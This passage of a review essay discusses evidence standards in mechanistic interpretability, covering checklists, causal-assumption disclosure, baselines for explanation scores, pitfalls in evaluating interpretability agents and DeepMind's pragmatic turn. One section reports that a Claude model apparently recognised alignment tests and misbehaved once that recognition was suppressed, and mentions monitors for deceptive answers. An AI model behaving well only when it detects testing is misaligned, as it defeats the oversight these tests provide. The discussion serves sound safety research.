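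The evidence for MURANO is limited so far. In one reproduction of a published study, it gave effects of 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. In another part of the same study, probe accuracies differed from the published ones by up to 10.5 percentage points. One of the experiments took 10 statements of code with MURANO and 14 with another library, but Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure usability or reproducibility. They did not test whether researchers make fewer errors with the tool.

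### Checklists and stated assumptions

A validity checklist applies the same criteria to every study. The web page *Case Study: Copy Suppression* uses 27 criteria to assess the work of McDougall and colleagues on copy suppression heads. It identifies real gaps in the work, which reports no confidence intervals, uses only one ablation method and one model, and does not test partly ablated heads.

But the verdicts are mostly labels such as "Pass" and "Partial", with no effect sizes, and some are debatable. The page lists the question of when the heads suppress a token and when they allow copying as "untested". McDougall and colleagues had at least partly tested this by recomputing L10H7's attention from the predicted tokens, and the share of the effect they recovered is more informative than either label. It is also unclear how 27 verdicts add up to the page's overall judgment, "Causally suggestive,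 approaching Mechanistically supported".

Another proposal concerns the assumptions behind causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to do five things:

1. Say whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the method that is supposed to establish it.
3. List the assumptions it depends on.
4. Test at least one of them.
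5. Explain how the conclusion would change if they were false.

For example, a researcher who patches a direction would have to state the assumption that the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway. This assumption failed in the examples of Makelov and colleagues.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Five of the ten treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. One person did all the coding, so these counts are open to dispute. A second audit found no such section in any of 30 papers, but this is weak evidence that none existed, because its two coders saw only each paper's abstract and basic details. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions, which suggests that the standard needs a clearer definition.

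Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that checking should continue after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, failed tests and small corrections, which now often end up in blog comments or chat servers. Researchers could also use it to find later claims that depend on a result since found to be wrong.

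The platform has no users yet, and the proposal depends on researchers doing work that brings little prestige. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They think guidelines should set minimum requirements and remain open to revision.

### Explanation scores beside rules that ignore the explanation

Chen proposes a more specific standard for scores of written explanations. Researchers would first choose a set of simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the words of the passage, such as counting marks. They would then report the best rule's score, S, next to the language model's score on the same items. The score would count as evidence about the explanation only if

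score with the real explanation > S, and score with a shuffled explanation ≤ S

The first condition ensures that the test rewards more than the known shortcuts. The second ensures that the language model does worse when it gets the wrong explanation. Chen also recommends removing the shortcuts where possible, by cutting passages at random positions and marking active and inactive passages the same way.

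If researchers don't think of a rule that uses some shortcut, S will be too low and a meaningless score may pass. A score can also fail even though the language model did use the explanation, because a rule may happen to do better. A failing score is therefore not good evidence about the explanation, but the explanation may still be accurate.

### When an AI agent does the research

AI agents can now run interpretability experiments, and the obvious way to evaluate them is to check whether they reproduce published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They gave it the components of six known circuits, including the name circuit in GPT-2 small, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could write prompts, patch activations and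 inspect attention, and it made an average of 14 tool calls per component.

GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones. They usually matched fairly well but not perfectly. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and gave a single answer did about as well, so the agent's extra experiments did not consistently improve this score.

The agent may also have memorised some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed individual heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of having memorised the circuit too. Claude's output during the analysis never indicated that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so a reader could easily have missed the problem.

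To test whether the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed the real experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed when up to 70% of the results were scrambled, but it fell substantially above that, so the agent made some use of the evidence. At the lower levels, accuracy may have held steady because memory helped the agent, because the real pattern was still clear enough to recover, or both.

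An agent can also guess an answer without running any experiments. Claude did this for a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, and the method it guessed was much like the published one. A report on such an agent should therefore include a no-experiment baseline, the same model's score when it sees only the task description. A stronger test would use newly trained models with known but unpublished mechanisms. Newer models' training data probably includes more interpretability papers, so the risk that they recall published answers is likely to grow.

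The published answers can be wrong or incomplete as well. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label has some basis, but an agent that rejected it after careful tests would lose marks.

The researchers therefore propose a score that does not depend on a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They swap the QK circuits and OV circuits of each pair of heads, measure the change, and check whether heads that an agent groups together are more interchangeable than heads from different groups. The score runs from −1 to 1. Random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18 on five tasks, and the published groupings scored between 0.02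 and 0.21.

The random comparison makes these numbers easier to interpret, but the method evaluates only how an agent groups the heads. An agent could group the right heads, describe their function wrongly and still get a high score. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and say it doesn't solve all the problems they found.

Agents can also check research. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) introduces a system of agents that runs a study's code and compares the results with the study's conclusions. The paper tests the system on 30 pieces of research by people and AI agents. Such a system could catch a conclusion that doesn't match the data. But rerunning the code for the 2021 diagram would have produced the same faulty diagram, so agents also have to check whether the code computes the stated formula.

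### Better controls or practical results

All these proposals try to make claims more reliable. Some researchers think interpretability has a different problem, that a reliable finding may be useless. Nanda (2025) explained in a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tests on current models that stand in for a later safety goal.

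*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's reasons. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, partly on making their reconstructions of activations more accurate, but found it hard to say what a small improvement in accuracy meant. It learned more by testing whether SAEs helped with a task. For example, it expected classifiers based on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Comparing the reconstruction error with a null distribution would not have revealed this.

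The team's main example of useful work involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that detection from its activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

Attributing the 8% to test recognition also requires a control showing that random directions of the same length don't produce a similar rise. A practical result also depends on how researchers measure success. Lan and colleagues point out that "the model steers well" means little until someone defines it, and that a benchmark may leave out the cases that matter. The DeepMind team makes a similar point about its own approach, noting that a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic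 deception.

Practical success can't establish a mechanism either. A direction that works through a normally dormant pathway, like those Makelov and colleagues found, might be useful for controlling a model but still be a poor account of how the model works.

The right evidence therefore depends on the claim. Engineers who claim that a monitor catches deceptive answers should test it on new deceptive answers and compare it with simpler monitors, but they don't need to know how it works. Researchers who claim that a head copies names need the controls, because no practical success would settle whether it does. The DeepMind team allows for such claims by accepting a falsifiable prediction as the proxy task when the aim is to understand something.

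The deeper disagreement is about which projects deserve researchers' time. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if interpretability has to compete with methods that never look inside the model, the work that survives will be whatever outperforms them, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their work. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. They argue that the field already has too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it.

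The team also holds studies of toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because these models may have quirks that don't carry over to the most capable ones. Much of the evidence about copying scores comes from small models like these. Better statistics can make a finding about GPT-2 small more certain, but researchers have to test other models to learn whether it applies to them.

### A minimum standard for exploratory work

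Researchers may object that full reporting takes too much time and money when they are only exploring. Most early ideas fail, and the DeepMind team aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. Testing a head against 1,000 random ones would waste time if the researcher dropped the idea the next day. In a very large model, each extra run can also be expensive.

This is a good argument against applying the whole checklist to every idea. It doesn't justify reporting a score with no context. Someone who shares an exploratory result can reasonably include:

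- the formula and the script
- the scores of all the components, not just the best one
- the number of measures and sets of prompts they tried
- the result of one cheap control, such as the same script run on shuffled labels or random weights

The first three take almost no extra work, because the researcher already has them after searching for the best head. The control may take only one more run. A single random network can't give a p-value below 0.5, but it can expose a large confound. In the study of SynFlowNet, one random network was enough to show that training had added almost nothing to the probe's score for drug-likeness.

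The researcher should also call the result exploratory and describe only what the score measures. After a first search, the researcher can fairly write "this head has the highest copying score of the 144 we tried", but not "this is the model's copying head". The full checklist becomes necessary when someone wants to treat the finding as established or base a safety decision on it. The original researcher doesn't have to complete it, because anyone with the script and the full list of scores can do so.
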